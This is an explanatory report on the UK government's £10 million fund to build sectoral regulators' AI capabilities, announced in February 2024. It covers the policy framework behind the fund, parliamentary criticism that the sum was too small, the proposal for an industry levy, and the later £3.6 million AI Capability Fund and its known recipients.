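# The UK's £10 million fund for regulators' AI capabilities (February 2024)

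## What the government announced in February 2024, and its case for the fund

On 6 February 2024 the UK's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT), the ministry responsible for AI policy, promised £10 million to help existing regulators build the skills and tools to deal with artificial intelligence. Britain has no single AI regulator. It relies on sectoral regulators, public bodies that each oversee one industry or area of law, as Ofcom does for communications and Ofgem for energy, and it expects them to deal with AI in their own fields. Ministers had publicly acknowledged that many of these regulators seemed to lack the expertise to do this, and the fund was a response to that problem.

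### The framework behind the fund

The arrangement dates from March 2023, when DSIT published a white paper (a formal statement of policy), the UK government's *A pro-innovation approach to AI regulation* (2023). In it ministers declined to create an AI regulator and, at least to begin with, to impose any new legal duties. They set out five principles instead and asked existing regulators to apply them within their own remits:

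- safety, security and robustness
- appropriate transparency and explainability
- fairness, which covers bias and discrimination
- accountability and governance
- contestability and redress, meaning that people should have some way to challenge a harmful AI decision and obtain a remedy

How a principle applies in practice depends on the sector. In one of the white paper's examples, the Financial Conduct Authority could promote technical standards against bias to lenders that use AI to score credit applicants, and the Equality and Human Rights Commission could do the same for employers that use it to score job candidates. Neither regulator would need a new law. Ministers reasoned that rigid legislation could hold back innovation and make it harder to respond as the technology changed, and that regulators could use their knowledge of their own fields to adapt the principles. They expected to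 add a statutory duty later for regulators to "have due regard" to the principles, but reserved the right to drop the idea if the voluntary version worked.

Alongside the regulators there would be a "central function", a set of activities inside government that included monitoring AI risks across the economy, scanning for new developments, evaluating the framework and helping innovators understand the rules. It would not duplicate the regulators' work, so the scheme depended mostly on the regulators themselves. The white paper acknowledged that government research had found potential gaps at many regulators, though not all. Some were gaps in knowledge, such as how the technology works, how one AI product can fall under several legal regimes at once, and how firms were using AI to disrupt existing markets. Others were organisational, such as the ability to spread knowledge among staff or to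 work with the bodies that write technical standards. The white paper listed many gaps of both kinds, but a grant can buy a tool or a training course more easily than it can change how an organisation works.

The UK government suggested two remedies: a common pool of AI experts for all regulators to draw on, and support for joint initiatives through which regulators would share their existing skills. It then consulted the public on the pool.

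### What ministers promised

The UK government published its consultation response ten months later, under the same title as the white paper, *A pro-innovation approach to AI regulation* (2024). The consultation had drawn 409 written responses. Nearly all respondents agreed that regulators should take the lead, but they argued that the government would have to improve regulators' capability for this to work. Over a quarter of the regulators that answered a question about support wanted more AI expertise. Most respondents liked the idea of the expert pool.

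DSIT announced £10 million for regulators instead of building the pool. It explained the need in one sentence, saying that some regulators had put the right expertise in place while others were "less prepared". The money would let regulators collaborate on practical tools for handling AI's risks and opportunities, within and across their remits. It would also pay for research on which they could base their approach for years to come. Later in the consultation response, ministers said they had dropped the pool because regulators had told them they needed tools and skills specific to their own fields, and support that respected their independence. The only indication of who should benefit is in the same passage, which refers to "those regulators with less mature AI expertise".

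This argument is reasonable. An expert on loan from a central team may know a lot about machine learning but very little about nuclear safety, and a regulator that relies on a minister's staff to understand a technology is to that extent less independent. But when the government announced the £10 million, it had not yet set up the replacement for the pool or decided how to spend the money. DSIT still had to design a "delivery model", and it would spend the coming months working with regulators to "identify the most promising opportunities to leverage this funding".

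A good deal was therefore missing on the day. Ministers named no recipients and published no criteria for choosing among regulators. They gave no sum per regulator and no split between tools, research and training, and neither passage on the fund explains how they arrived at £10 million. The nearest thing to a timetable is a list of next steps for 2024, which includes the launch of "a new £10 million programme". Most of its neighbours on the list have a deadline: a steering committee in the spring, regulators' updates by 30 April, more guidance by the summer. The fund has only the year. (Ministers gave Parliament a timetable later.)

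The most concrete example of what the money might buy is "new technical tools for examining AI systems", which DSIT suggested in the UK government's press release of the same day, *UK signals step change for regulators to strengthen AI leadership*. A trade-press report from the following day, PublicTechnology's *Ministers commit £10m to boost regulators’ AI expertise* (2024), quoted the government's description of the fund at length but named no recipients.

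### A tenth of the package

The fund was one part of an announcement of "over £100 million". Michelle Donelan (2024), then Secretary of State for Science, Innovation and Technology, itemised the package in a written statement to Parliament:

| Item | Amount |
|---|---|
| Nine AI research hubs | £80 million |
| Regulators' AI capabilities | £10 million |
| Research partnership with the US on responsible AI | £9 million |
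| Studies of responsible AI in education, policing and the creative industries | £2 million |
| Total | £101 million |

About nine-tenths of the money was for research. The nine hubs are university projects on subjects such as chemistry, electronics and the mathematics of AI. They were to share £80 million, an average of just under £9 million each, which is nearly as much as the £10 million for all the regulators together.

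Two different totals of about £100 million were in circulation that day. UK Research and Innovation (UKRI), the public body that funds most of this research, listed sums in *£100m boost in AI research will propel transformative innovations* that add up to £98.6 million, excluding the regulators' money. They include £7.6 million for a second phase of a responsible-AI programme, which Donelan left out of the statement to Parliament. The UK government also publicised £19 million from an existing fund for 21 projects to develop trustworthy AI products. The regulators' share is £10 million whichever total is used.

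### The case for a small sum

Ministers often described the fund as a "jumpstart". They did not present the £10 million as the budget for regulating AI in Britain. Regulators already had staff, income and legal powers, and several had begun to use them on AI before the fund was announced. The Information Commissioner's Office had updated its guidance on AI and data protection. The Competition and Markets Authority had reviewed foundation models, the large general-purpose systems that developers adapt to many uses, and the medicines regulator had been working on AI in medical devices since 2021. Ministers' best argument was that the slower regulators needed equipment and help getting started. If one regulator pays to develop a method for examining an AI system, another can adapt it for much less, so a modest fund goes further when spent on things regulators can share than when divided among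 them for running costs.

The consultation response also described other support for regulators. UKRI promised to improve links between regulators and the AI research it already funded, including its doctoral training centres and the Alan Turing Institute, the national institute for data science and AI. A steering committee of officials and key regulators would coordinate the work from spring 2024. DSIT would work with other departments and the regulators to review whether existing powers and remits left gaps. It had recruited a team to monitor risks that cut across sectors, so that each regulator would not have to do so alone. It also published guidance on the five principles the same day.

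Pay may matter more than any of these, because regulators have to compete with technology companies for AI specialists. In *HM Government Response to Professor Dame Angela McLean’s Pro-Innovation Regulation of Technologies* (2023), ministers accepted eleven of the twelve recommendations from a review by the government's chief scientific adviser, including one on regulators' pay and conditions. By February 2024 they were still "exploring" how to support specialist skills, with more flexible pay as one option.

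The supporting measures added less than the length of the list suggests, at least when they were announced. UKRI's promise concerned links to research and included no new budget for regulators. The review of powers had no completion date. A steering committee can stop regulators from duplicating each other's work, but it cannot provide a data scientist to a regulator that has none. The argument for a small fund therefore relied on measures that were mostly still plans. Pay flexibility was the most useful of these, but also the least certain.

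Ministers also made an argument about timing for the framework as a whole, and it applies to the fund too. Donelan told Parliament that legislating too soon could stifle innovation, and that a principles-based approach could adapt as the technology changed. If the framework was provisional, it made some sense to spend a little, learn what regulators needed and then decide on the rest. That would be a good defence of a first instalment, but ministers did not call the fund one or promise more money later.

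The press release included endorsements. Lila Ibrahim, chief operating officer of Google DeepMind, was "particularly supportive" of giving regulators further resources, and Markus Anderljung of the Centre for the Governance of AI, a research organisation, welcomed the concrete steps to support them. Julian David, who led the trade association techUK, wanted the funding delivered quickly. The government selected these comments, so they show little more than that the idea had reputable supporters. Kate Jones, speaking in the same release for the Digital Regulation Cooperation Forum (DRCF), did not mention the £10 million. Ofcom, the Information Commissioner's Office, the Competition and Markets Authority and the Financial Conduct Authority work together through the DRCF. The House of Commons committee that scrutinises DSIT later judged the sum insufficient.

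### The letters to regulators

At about the same time ministers wrote to a number of regulators asking each to publish an account of its approach to AI by 30 April 2024. The addressees, as a footnote to the consultation response gives them, were:

- Ofcom (communications)
- the Information Commissioner's Office (data protection)
- the Financial Conduct Authority (conduct of financial firms)
- the Competition and Markets Authority (competition and consumer protection)
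- the Equality and Human Rights Commission
- the Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency
- Ofsted (schools and children's services in England)
- the Legal Services Board
- the Office for Nuclear Regulation
- Ofqual (qualifications and exams in England)
- the Health and Safety Executive (mainly workplace safety)
- the Bank of England
- Ofgem (gas and electricity)

Ministers asked thirteen regulators for updates, as well as the Office for Product Safety and Standards, which is part of a government department. They also encouraged any other regulator with an interest in AI to publish one.

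In her *Letter from DSIT Secretary of State to the Office of Communications* (2024), dated 1 February, Donelan asked Ofcom to describe the risks of AI in its field, the steps it was taking on the five principles and its plans for the next twelve months. She also asked it to assess its capability against what it thought it needed, including, with figures if possible, how many people worked on AI, what budget they had and which skills were lacking. She acknowledged that Ofcom, as an independent regulator, could decide the form and substance of its reply. The UK government's *Letter from DSIT and DBT Secretaries of State* to the Competition and Markets Authority differed in tone, as ministers passed on a concern from the consultation that regulators should be taking AI "seriously".

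These figures would have helped DSIT decide how large the fund should be, but it announced the fund twelve weeks before they were due. DSIT could still use them to decide where the money should go, but ministers did not give that as a reason for asking, and the letter to Ofcom does not mention the fund. Ministers wanted the public to see how regulators were applying the principles. They also planned to use the replies to help decide whether regulators needed a statutory duty after all.

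Some press coverage nevertheless treated the two groups as the same. Caitlin Andrews reported in *UK DSIT lays out innovation-focused AI strategy*, written for the privacy association IAPP, that the agencies "targeted for the 10 million GBP funding" would have to submit their strategies by 30 April. The consultation response does not connect the two, as it lists the letters' addressees in a footnote but names no regulators when it describes the fund. The groups need not be similar, since ministers wanted the fund to help regulators with less mature expertise in particular, whereas the letters went to all four members of the DRCF, including the two whose AI work DSIT presented as an example. DSIT later told Parliament, in a written answer carried by Parallel Parliament, that the white paper and the response "did not refer to specific regulators", which is accurate for the fund but hard to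 reconcile with the footnote.

The 2024 list reflected the priorities of the time. In January 2026, DSIT wrote to regulators again, asking 19 of them for plans to enable AI-powered innovation, according to a written answer by the minister Kanishka Narayan (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence*. Compared with the 2024 list, the one in the UK government's *How will regulators enable safe AI-powered innovation* adds the Civil Aviation Authority and the Care Quality Commission and drops Ofcom.

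All thirteen regulators replied, and DSIT collected their updates on 1 May in the UK government's *Regulators’ strategic approaches to AI* (2024). DSIT mentioned the fund there among its measures of support. It still described the fund as £10 million to "jumpstart" regulators' capabilities and did not name a recipient.

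## The case that £10 million was too little

In *Governance of artificial intelligence (AI)* (2024), the House of Commons Science, Innovation and Technology Committee concluded that the £10 million was "clearly insufficient". The report came out on 28 May, less than four weeks after DSIT published the regulators' updates, and ended an inquiry of more than a year and a half. Six of the committee's eleven members, including its chair, Greg Clark, were Conservatives, as were the ministers who had announced the fund, so the criticism did not come only from the opposition. With a general election approaching, the committee addressed its recommendations to whichever party won.

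### The argument from capacity

The committee thought that sectoral regulators would need legal powers, coordination with one another, and resources to put the white paper's principles into practice. It called the resource problem "capacity". Its main example was Ofcom, which had to put a large set of new powers into effect under the recently passed Online Safety Act 2023 while working out how to respond to AI across the rest of its remit. Other regulators would have to carry out long and expensive investigations. All of them would have to pay more attention to what AI tools were producing in their sectors, without neglecting their existing objectives on innovation and growth.

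Much of the evidence for this predated the fund. Dame Melanie Dawes, Ofcom's chief executive, had told the committee in October 2023 that the Treasury had for many years kept Ofcom under a "flat cash budget cap", which does not rise with inflation. She said Ofcom had become good at finding efficiencies but would need new resources if ministers wanted it to do more on AI. Some regulators had told the Committee on Standards in Public Life, which advises the government on ethical standards, that tight finances limited how quickly and widely they could deal with AI. The committee also cited a House of Lords inquiry into regulators in general, which found that some appeared to lack the resources for their existing work and that others had taken on new duties without enough extra money.

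The critics' case is strongest on staffing, because ministers described the fund as a "jumpstart" but staff need salaries every year. A method for examining a credit-scoring model is useful only if the regulator has staff who can run it, interpret the results and defend them when the lender objects. If a regulator is already short of people for its ordinary work, a grant for new tools may even add to their workload.

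However, the committee did not estimate how much would be enough, and the only calculation it offered was about something else. The regulators' replies to the ministers' letters were public by the time it finished its report. It cited the government's collection of them for the number of regulators involved, but did not add up what they said they needed. "Clearly insufficient" was therefore a judgement about workload.

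### The comparison with Microsoft

If fourteen regulators shared the £10 million equally, the committee wrote, each would get about 0.0085% of Microsoft's reported annual UK turnover. It did not set out the steps, but they are easy to reconstruct:

- £10 million ÷ 14 = about £714,000 for each regulator
- £714,000 ÷ 0.000085 = about £8.4 billion, the turnover that the percentage implies

The committee's arithmetic is sound. The committee took the turnover, for the year to June 2023, from a report in *The Times* with "£8bn" in its headline. Exactly £8 billion would give 0.0089%, so the committee presumably used a less rounded figure.

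The committee's percentage is so small partly because it compares one regulator's share of the fund with the whole company's sales. The entire fund comes to about 0.12% of the same turnover, fourteen times the committee's figure. The imbalance is very large either way, since Microsoft's UK business took in £10 million roughly every ten and a half hours and £714,000 every 45 minutes.

The equal split is also an assumption. The committee counted the bodies that ministers had asked for updates, but ministers had not named those bodies as recipients and had wanted the money to help the less prepared regulators. When the updates came out, the trade association techUK judged that the four members of the DRCF had the most comprehensive plans, with the resources and expertise to back them. If those four received nothing, the other ten would get £1 million each. But techUK also told a Lords inquiry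 that there were more than 95 existing regulators, and an equal split among 95 would give each about £105,000.

A bigger difficulty is that a company's turnover does not measure what it costs to oversee AI. Microsoft sells much besides AI, and turnover is not profit. If its UK sales doubled, the Equality and Human Rights Commission would not need twice as many people to check whether recruitment software discriminates. Much of the work the white paper gave regulators concerns the banks, employers and hospitals that use AI, and how much supervision they need depends on how they use it. A better test would start with how many specialists a regulator needs, for how long, and what they cost. If each cost £100,000 a year including overheads, a figure used here only for illustration, an equal share of the fund would pay for seven people for one year, or two for about three and a half years. That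 might make a large difference to a small regulator with no such staff, but it would probably make little difference to Ofcom.

The comparison is relevant to a contest between a regulator and a developer. The developer can outbid the regulator for specialists, and can afford more lawyers and technical evidence if the regulator investigates it. The committee seems to have had this in mind when it argued, in a press release carried by Wired-Gov, that regulators must be equipped to hold developers with vast resources to account. Clark made a similar point in LBC's *AI regulators in UK are ‘under-resourced’, warns science committee chairman* (2024). But no regulator needs to match Microsoft's budget to do this. Financial regulators have less income than the banks they supervise, and rely on legal powers to demand information and impose penalties, and on enough skilled staff to use those powers.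 The Microsoft figure shows that developers could easily afford to contribute more, but not how much more regulators need.

### More public money, or a levy

The committee said the next government "must" announce further financial support, agreed in consultation with regulators and proportionate to the task. It said the government "should also consider" a one-off or recurring levy on industry, which regulators could use to supplement or replace Treasury money for their work on AI.

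A grant and a levy differ mainly in who pays and who can stop paying. The Treasury funds a grant from general taxation, so it competes with hospitals and schools for money. Ministers decide its size and can let it lapse at the next spending review. A levy is a compulsory charge on companies in the industry, so the firms whose products create the regulators' work pay for it instead of taxpayers. A recurring levy also gives regulators an income they can use to hire permanent staff. A one-off levy would be closer to the £10 million fund, except that companies would pay for it. It could buy equipment or research, but regulators would still need another source of money for permanent salaries.

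British regulators commonly charge the industries they regulate. The Commons science committee noted that the Financial Conduct Authority gets all its funding from fees on the firms it regulates, and that the Information Commissioner's Office combines fees with a government grant. Ofcom charges broadcasters, telecoms companies and postal firms according to their revenues and the amount of work it does in each sector. In the United States, the Food and Drug Administration is funded by both user fees and money from Congress.

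Ofcom's income comes from companies, but the government's spending review still caps what it may spend, and this is the cap that Dawes complained about. Ofcom, or any regulator under a similar cap, could not spend extra money from a levy unless the government also raised the cap.

The committee proposed no rate and left open the harder question of which firms should pay. A charge on developers would follow from the comparison with Microsoft, where 0.12% of the company's £8.4 billion turnover would replace the entire fund. But a developer's models may be in use in finance, medicine and schools at once, so someone would have to divide the proceeds among regulators. A charge on firms that use AI would be closer to what sectoral regulators supervise. Many of those firms already pay fees, though, and they would need to know what counts as using AI, which by 2024 could include almost any business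 with office software. Regulators might also become too attentive to the companies that fund them. A rate fixed in law would reduce that risk, since no company could threaten to withhold its share.

### The critics who wanted speed and powers

The House of Lords Communications and Digital Committee (2024) criticised ministers for relying on sectoral regulators to deliver the white paper while being "too slow to give them the tools". Its report on large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, came out on 2 February, four days before the £10 million was announced, so it does not assess the fund. The committee called for faster resourcing of the central support teams inside government, which is a different remedy from a grant to regulators. It also wanted new powers for some regulators to investigate and impose sanctions, guidelines across sectors, and a legal review of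 who is liable when AI causes harm.

On the day of the announcement, Donelan promised the same committee that the government would "stay on top of" what regulators needed, according to Real World Data Science's *£10m for UK regulators to 'jumpstart' AI capabilities* (2024). In her formal reply to the report on 17 April, Donelan (2024) presented the fund as the government's answer on resources, but conceded that it would not be "a 'fix all' solution". She pointed again to the work on more flexible pay and said that DSIT was exploring "additional options to upskill regulators", but didn't name any or give a sum. Ministers had therefore accepted, about six weeks before the Commons report, that regulators would need more than the fund, but not that the fund itself should be bigger.

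When the House of Lords Communications and Digital Committee published the government's reply on 2 May, it gave prominence to other disagreements. The title of its notice, *Lords Communications Committee publishes government response to Large Language Model report*, continues with a call for more action on copyright and market competition.

Donelan's reply contains a more important concession, about regulators' powers. DSIT had been examining how the law allocates responsibility between the developer of a model, the business that uses it, and those in between. Its early findings were that a business could be "on the hook" for risks it could neither fully understand nor reduce, because they arose when someone else trained the model. Existing laws and regulatory powers could make it hard to hold the developer to account. A larger fund would not solve this, because a regulator with no authority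 over the company that built a model cannot make it change anything, however many data scientists the regulator hires.

The Commons committee treated gaps in regulators' powers as a separate problem from funding. It welcomed the government's promise to review those powers, but said that it was too late to legislate before the election if the review found gaps, and warned that this could undermine the whole approach. The four DRCF regulators had told the committee that they were well placed to deal with AI in their sectors, although Dawes supported having a team in government to look for gaps between regulators.

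Neither remedy replaces the other. A power to inspect a company's AI system is of little use to a regulator whose staff cannot interpret what they find. *Lack of resources greatest hurdle for regulating AI, MPs told* (Computer Weekly, 2026) reports that regulators made much the same point to another parliamentary committee that year. But the two remedies differ in cost, and ministers can increase a grant within a budget, whereas new powers usually require an Act of Parliament.

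### Labour's reply

Labour won the election in July 2024, so a different government answered the Commons committee. Parliament published the answer on 10 January 2025, more than seven months after the original report, as the House of Commons Science, Innovation and Technology Committee's *Governance of artificial intelligence (AI)* (2025). The new ministers kept the arrangement they had inherited. Whittaker, in *Governance of AI*, a summary for the law firm Burges Salmon, quotes them as "committed to ensuring that regulators have the right expertise and resources" to make decisions about AI. He adds that the government would keep funding improvements to regulators' AI capabilities.

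Whittaker gives no amount for that funding and reports no decision on the levy. The other lawyers' summaries, including Wiggin's *Governance of AI* and A&O Shearman's *UK Government response to report on governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2025), do not either. The summaries are short, and Whittaker says that the government responded to each of the committee's 62 recommendations, so ministers may have said something about a levy that the lawyers left out. But ministers are unlikely to have agreed to one, because a new tax on AI companies would have been news to the lawyers' clients.

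Much of the government's practical help took other forms. According to SCL's *UK government publishes response to Science, Innovation and Technology Committee report* (2025), ministers pointed to the AI and Digital Hub, the DRCF's advice service for innovators, and to the Regulatory Innovation Office (RIO), which DSIT had set up in October 2024. The RIO was meant to help regulators update their rules, approve new products faster and work together smoothly. That may help companies waiting for a decision, but it does not by itself give regulators the capacity that the committee found lacking, and faster approvals could require more specialist staff.

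Ministers went further in responding to the argument about powers. They promised legislation to place binding requirements on the few companies developing the most powerful models, and said they would consult on it. This addressed part of the gap Donelan had described, since the duties would fall on developers, but left open how sectoral regulators would pay for their work on AI. The government returned to that question a few days later in its response to the AI Opportunities Action Plan, an independent report by the technology investor Matt Clifford. The plan's recommendations, as Burges Salmon summarised them, included a commitment to fund regulators to scale up their AI capabilities.

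## Where the money went and which regulators received it

It is unclear whether any regulator received money from the £10 million fund. Ministers planned to open it in the summer of 2024, but a general election came first, and neither the outgoing government nor its successor appears to have announced that it had launched, cancelled or renamed the fund. In 2025 the Regulatory Innovation Office (RIO) began paying regulators through a different scheme, the AI Capability Fund, worth up to £3.6 million. That money is easier to trace, but the government's announcements about it do not mention the £10 million.

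### The £10 million after the announcement

In spring 2024 an MP asked DSIT how much of the £10 million it had allocated. The minister's reply gave no figure. According to the text on Parallel Parliament, the government was "moving at pace to design the mechanism" for distributing the money, expected to launch the fund "this summer", and would allocate the money in 2024-25 and 2025-26. The reply dates from April or May, after the new financial year began and before Parliament closed for the election.

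The fund would have averaged £5 million a year over two years. Two or three months after announcing it, DSIT still had no way to pay the money out. The fund was due to launch in the summer that Labour took office.

Within days of winning the election, the new government commissioned Matt Clifford's AI Opportunities Action Plan. Ministers accepted his recommendation to fund regulators' AI capabilities in a formal response in January 2025, the UK government's *AI Opportunities Action Plan* (2025). Clifford thought some of these capabilities needed urgent attention, but ministers promised only an assessment. Each sponsor department, the ministry responsible for a regulator, would identify the capabilities its regulators would need, taking account of their existing funding. DSIT would then assess the results with the Treasury's help, before the 2025 Spending Review set departments' budgets.

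This time the assessment would come before the amount was set, although thirteen regulators had already answered the same question the previous spring. The response gave no amount for regulators and did not mention the £10 million.

Ministers also accepted three other recommendations on regulators:

- sponsor departments would stress safe AI innovation in their strategic guidance to regulators
- the RIO would pick sectors with high growth potential and work with their regulators on initiatives such as regulatory sandboxes, supervised trials in which firms test a product while the regulator learns how its rules apply
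- regulators with significant AI activities would report publicly on what they had done to promote AI innovation

All three aim to help companies bring AI into use. Of the four commitments, only the one on capabilities also mentioned mitigating AI's risks.

In April 2025 a Conservative peer, Lord Kirkhope, reminded the House of Lords that the government had admitted regulators' capabilities needed much enhancement, and asked for reassurance. The science minister, Lord Vallance, cited the RIO, an older grant scheme called the Regulators' Pioneer Fund, and the work of the DRCF, a forum of four digital regulators. He added that regulators had been encouraged to bid for AI money in the Spending Review. The exchange, in Parallel Parliament's *AI* (2025), does not mention the £10 million, which on the original timetable should have been in its second year. Vallance would have had good reason to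 mention a fund of that size if it were open, so the omission suggests that it was not running, though a short reply in the Lords is weak evidence.

DSIT's budget documents are not detailed enough to settle the matter. DSIT's *Supplementary Estimate 2025-26*, which explains changes to its budget during the year, gives a capital budget of about £14.5 billion. £10 million is less than 0.1% of that, and the spending breakdown lists neither fund separately. "Innovative Regulation" comes under a heading with a capital budget of £10.3 million, while AI policy shares a much larger heading with broadband, Ofcom and the Information Commissioner's Office. The similarity between the £10.3 million and the promised £10 million is weak evidence that they are the same money, because the £10.3 million is one year's budget, the plan at the start of that year was £8.1 million, and the RIO had other grants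 to pay.

### The AI Capability Fund

The press release for Technology Secretary Peter Kyle's Mansion House speech on 3 September 2025, *Investment in British AI companies hits record levels*, was mostly about private investment. In it, the UK government also promised £2.7 million to develop regulators' AI capability, so that they could "streamline the regulatory environment" and speed up the commercialisation of new technologies. Two of the recipients named the fund, although the press release did not.

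Regulators had to compete for the money, and the Regulatory Innovation Office (RIO) assessed their bids, according to the Office for Nuclear Regulation's announcement of its own award. The announcements do not include the RIO's scoring method or the names of unsuccessful applicants.

The total grew by £900,000 between September and 21 October, when the Regulatory Innovation Office (2025) put the fund at "up to £3.6 million" in a report on its first year. Elsewhere, however, the report described the full £3.6 million as already awarded. On 22 October, the Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA) announced a grant of £859,650 from the fund. That would account for nearly all of the increase, though neither body said so.

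The known recipients are:

| Recipient | Project | Sum announced |
|---|---|---|
| MHRA | Using AI and NHS data to predict harmful interactions between medicines | £859,650 |
| DRCF | Prototype digital library of regulations and policy for businesses | £800,000 |
| Office for Nuclear Regulation | Regulatory sandbox for AI in nuclear installations, September 2025 to March 2026 | £261,028 |
| Ofgem | AI tool to speed up approvals for energy infrastructure | Not given |
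| Civil Aviation Authority | AI analysis of accident reports; trials of AI assistants and simulators for drone approvals | Not given |
| Information Commissioner's Office | Groundwork for real-world testing of AI data protection technologies | Not given |
| Centre for Connected and Autonomous Vehicles | Research on rules for off-road autonomous vehicles | Not given |

The three published sums total £1,920,678, or 53% of £3.6 million. If there were no other recipients and the RIO awarded the full amount, the other four recipients shared about £1.68 million, an average of £420,000 each. A little of the money went to the Centre for Connected and Autonomous Vehicles, which is a unit within government and not a regulator.

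The RIO's report describes several health projects together and attributes the money to both of its schemes, which makes it easy to put a project under the wrong fund. MHRA's *Side effects from drug interactions to be predicted by AI* (2025) lists the agency's awards separately. Of these, only the drug-interaction study received money from the AI Capability Fund. The Regulators' Pioneer Fund paid £1 million for AI tools to assist the MHRA's assessors and £259,250 for work on artificial patient data in clinical trials. The Pioneer Fund also provided more than £480,000 to the Care Quality Commission (CQC), which inspects health and social care in England, to test software that records and transcribes conversations during inspections, according to a CQC bulletin (2025).

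The AI Capability Fund may be the £10 million fund under another name. DSIT was responsible for both, both were meant to improve regulators' AI capabilities, and the grants fell in 2025-26, the second of the two years in the original timetable. But the RIO called its fund "new", and £3.6 million is little more than a third of what ministers had promised. The UK government's January progress report, *AI Opportunities Action Plan* (2026), lists the £3.6 million under "additional funding for regulators" without stating what it was additional to. Even if the RIO inherited some of the earlier money, £6.4 million would be unexplained.

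### Overseeing AI and using it

In 2024 ministers had mainly talked about regulators overseeing AI, which means examining the systems that companies make or use, for example to check whether a bank's credit-scoring model treats applicants fairly. The RIO described the AI Capability Fund in terms of regulators using AI themselves, as they would if they ran a system to summarise applications. The awards would let regulators "test how AI can increase their productivity and impact", and the report's summary of the fund mentions faster approvals and lower compliance burdens.

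The projects are more mixed than this description suggests. Those at Ofgem and the Civil Aviation Authority (CAA) are clearly about the regulators' own work. Ofgem wants its tool to speed up the delivery of up to £30 billion for infrastructure projects. The CAA describes early work on whether AI can extract and organise information from accident investigation reports, which could help its safety staff find patterns across accidents. Its trials of AI assistants and simulators are meant to make it easier to approve new drone technologies safely.

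The nuclear project, by contrast, is about AI that companies want to use. Possible test cases included software that interprets the radiographs nuclear operators take to check welds for internal flaws, and software that helps sort intermediate-level radioactive waste from low-level waste. The Office for Nuclear Regulation planned to examine such cases in detailed sessions with industry, alongside the Environment Agency, and to work out how regulation could support safe use. This is close to what ministers described in 2024. Examining one weld-inspection system in detail should help a regulator judge the next.

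Two other projects mainly concern oversight. The Information Commissioner's Office is preparing for real-world tests in which developers can make sure their products comply with data protection law. The Centre for Connected and Autonomous Vehicles is researching what rules should apply to self-driving vehicles at airports, ports and factories, where companies want more legal certainty.

The MHRA and DRCF projects, which together received 46% of the £3.6 million, are harder to classify. In the MHRA's study, scientists from the agency, the company PhaSER Biomedical and the University of Dundee will use AI to search anonymised NHS data for signs of harmful interactions between medicines, focusing on heart and circulatory drugs. They will then test those signs in laboratory models that mimic how the human body processes drugs. The study is meant to lead to a tool for doctors, so it is closer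 to medical research than to either kind of regulatory work. It will also produce guidance for developers on using AI and real-world data as evidence, and the MHRA's assessors could learn from it how to judge such evidence.

The DRCF's library is meant to give businesses a single place to find and understand digital regulation. When it announced the grant, the DRCF (2025) did not say what part AI would play in the library. The library may be very useful to a company unsure which of four regulators' rules apply to its product, but it is less obvious how it would help any of the four examine an AI system.

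Paying regulators to use AI can reasonably be justified even if the aim is better oversight. Staff who have tested a tool on their own documents will have seen it make mistakes, and may be more sceptical when a company presents something similar. If the tool saves time on routine applications, the regulator can also move people to more difficult work, which would partly address the Commons committee's complaint about capacity. But using AI and overseeing it require only some of the same skills. An official who learns to check an AI summary of an accident report has not learned how to test a lender's model for discrimination. A regulator under pressure to approve things faster may also use the time it saves for more approvals.

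Some regulators were doing oversight work outside their grant-funded projects. Ofgem's *AI technical sandbox* sets out a 12-month pilot, due to start in late autumn 2026, in which energy companies can test AI under the regulator's supervision. Ofgem's announcement does not link it to the AI Capability Fund. The Civil Aviation Authority has also published principles on how airlines and airports should treat passengers when using AI. The purpose of a single grant therefore shows what the RIO was willing to pay for, but is a poor guide to all of a regulator's work on AI.

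The government's letters to regulators changed in a similar way. The 2024 letters focused on risks and capability. According to Narayan, in January 2026 DSIT asked each regulator to publish a plan by May with "clear, ambitious goals" for safe AI adoption and responsible innovation, and then to report every year on how its approach had enabled innovation and growth.

### The regulators with no known grant

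Of the thirteen regulators that ministers wrote to in 2024, four had their own projects in the AI Capability Fund: the MHRA, Ofgem, the Information Commissioner's Office and the Office for Nuclear Regulation. Ofcom, the Financial Conduct Authority and the Competition and Markets Authority had a share in the DRCF's library. Six do not appear among the known recipients:

- the Equality and Human Rights Commission
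- Ofsted
- the Legal Services Board
- Ofqual
- the Health and Safety Executive
- the Bank of England

The Bank of England is not among the recipients, but it hardly needs a small grant. The absence of the Equality and Human Rights Commission is more troubling, because employers in every sector can buy recruitment software that may be biased. The regulators of schools, exams and legal services are also missing.

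The AI Capability Fund does not seem to have favoured the less prepared regulators that ministers had in mind in 2024. Its second-largest known grant went to the DRCF, whose members techUK had rated most highly. The Office for Nuclear Regulation had already run an AI sandbox, and the MHRA also had previous experience with AI.

A competition probably favours such bodies. A regulator needs someone who knows what AI could do in its field to write a convincing bid, and the regulators with the greatest need are the least likely to employ that person. The RIO's priorities may also have mattered. In its first year it concentrated on space, engineering biology, drones and other autonomous technology, and AI in healthcare, and its chair, Lord Willetts, wrote of backing "pro-innovation regulators". A regulator of exams or equality law does not obviously fit that programme.

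Regulators outside the nuclear sector may benefit too, because the Office for Nuclear Regulation planned to share what it learned through a network of health and safety regulators. The six may also have obtained money for AI through their sponsor departments in the Spending Review, as Vallance had suggested they could try. Any such money would be harder to see than the RIO's grants.

### Results and later money

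The projects were due to finish in spring 2026, when the RIO planned to hold a hackathon with IBM. Regulators and experts would design AI tools together, such as one that gives a company immediate feedback on a draft application. The RIO does not appear to have published an evaluation of the projects, or figures showing that any of the tools made a regulator faster.

In May 2026 an MP asked how effective the Regulatory Innovation Office (RIO) had been in reducing approval times for emerging technologies. The DSIT minister Kanishka Narayan gave the AI Capability Fund as an example of the office's work and explained its purpose, but reported no time saved (Parallel Parliament, *Regulatory Innovation Office*, 2026). He said the RIO was working with regulators to set performance indicators and milestones in its first priority areas. That work came late for the fund, because it is difficult to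 show that a tool has shortened approvals without measuring how long they took before it was introduced. Narayan did not say whether the projects had measured this.

A year into the Action Plan, ministers counted 38 of its 50 commitments as met. The law firm Lewis Silkin's *AI report card update* (2026) noted that only half of the commitments on regulation had been met.

The RIO has continued to pay for individual projects. HTN's *MHRA to launch AI sandbox for medicines development and testing* (2026) reports that the office is funding a trial of AI tools that predict how the body will absorb and process a medicine, and whether the medicine may cause harm. The MHRA planned to start work with companies and universities in summer 2026 and to test up to five approaches in the first phase. HTN does not say how much the RIO is paying or which of its funds the money came from. The project is clearly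 about oversight, because drug developers will increasingly submit such predictions as evidence and the MHRA wants to know how far it can rely on them.

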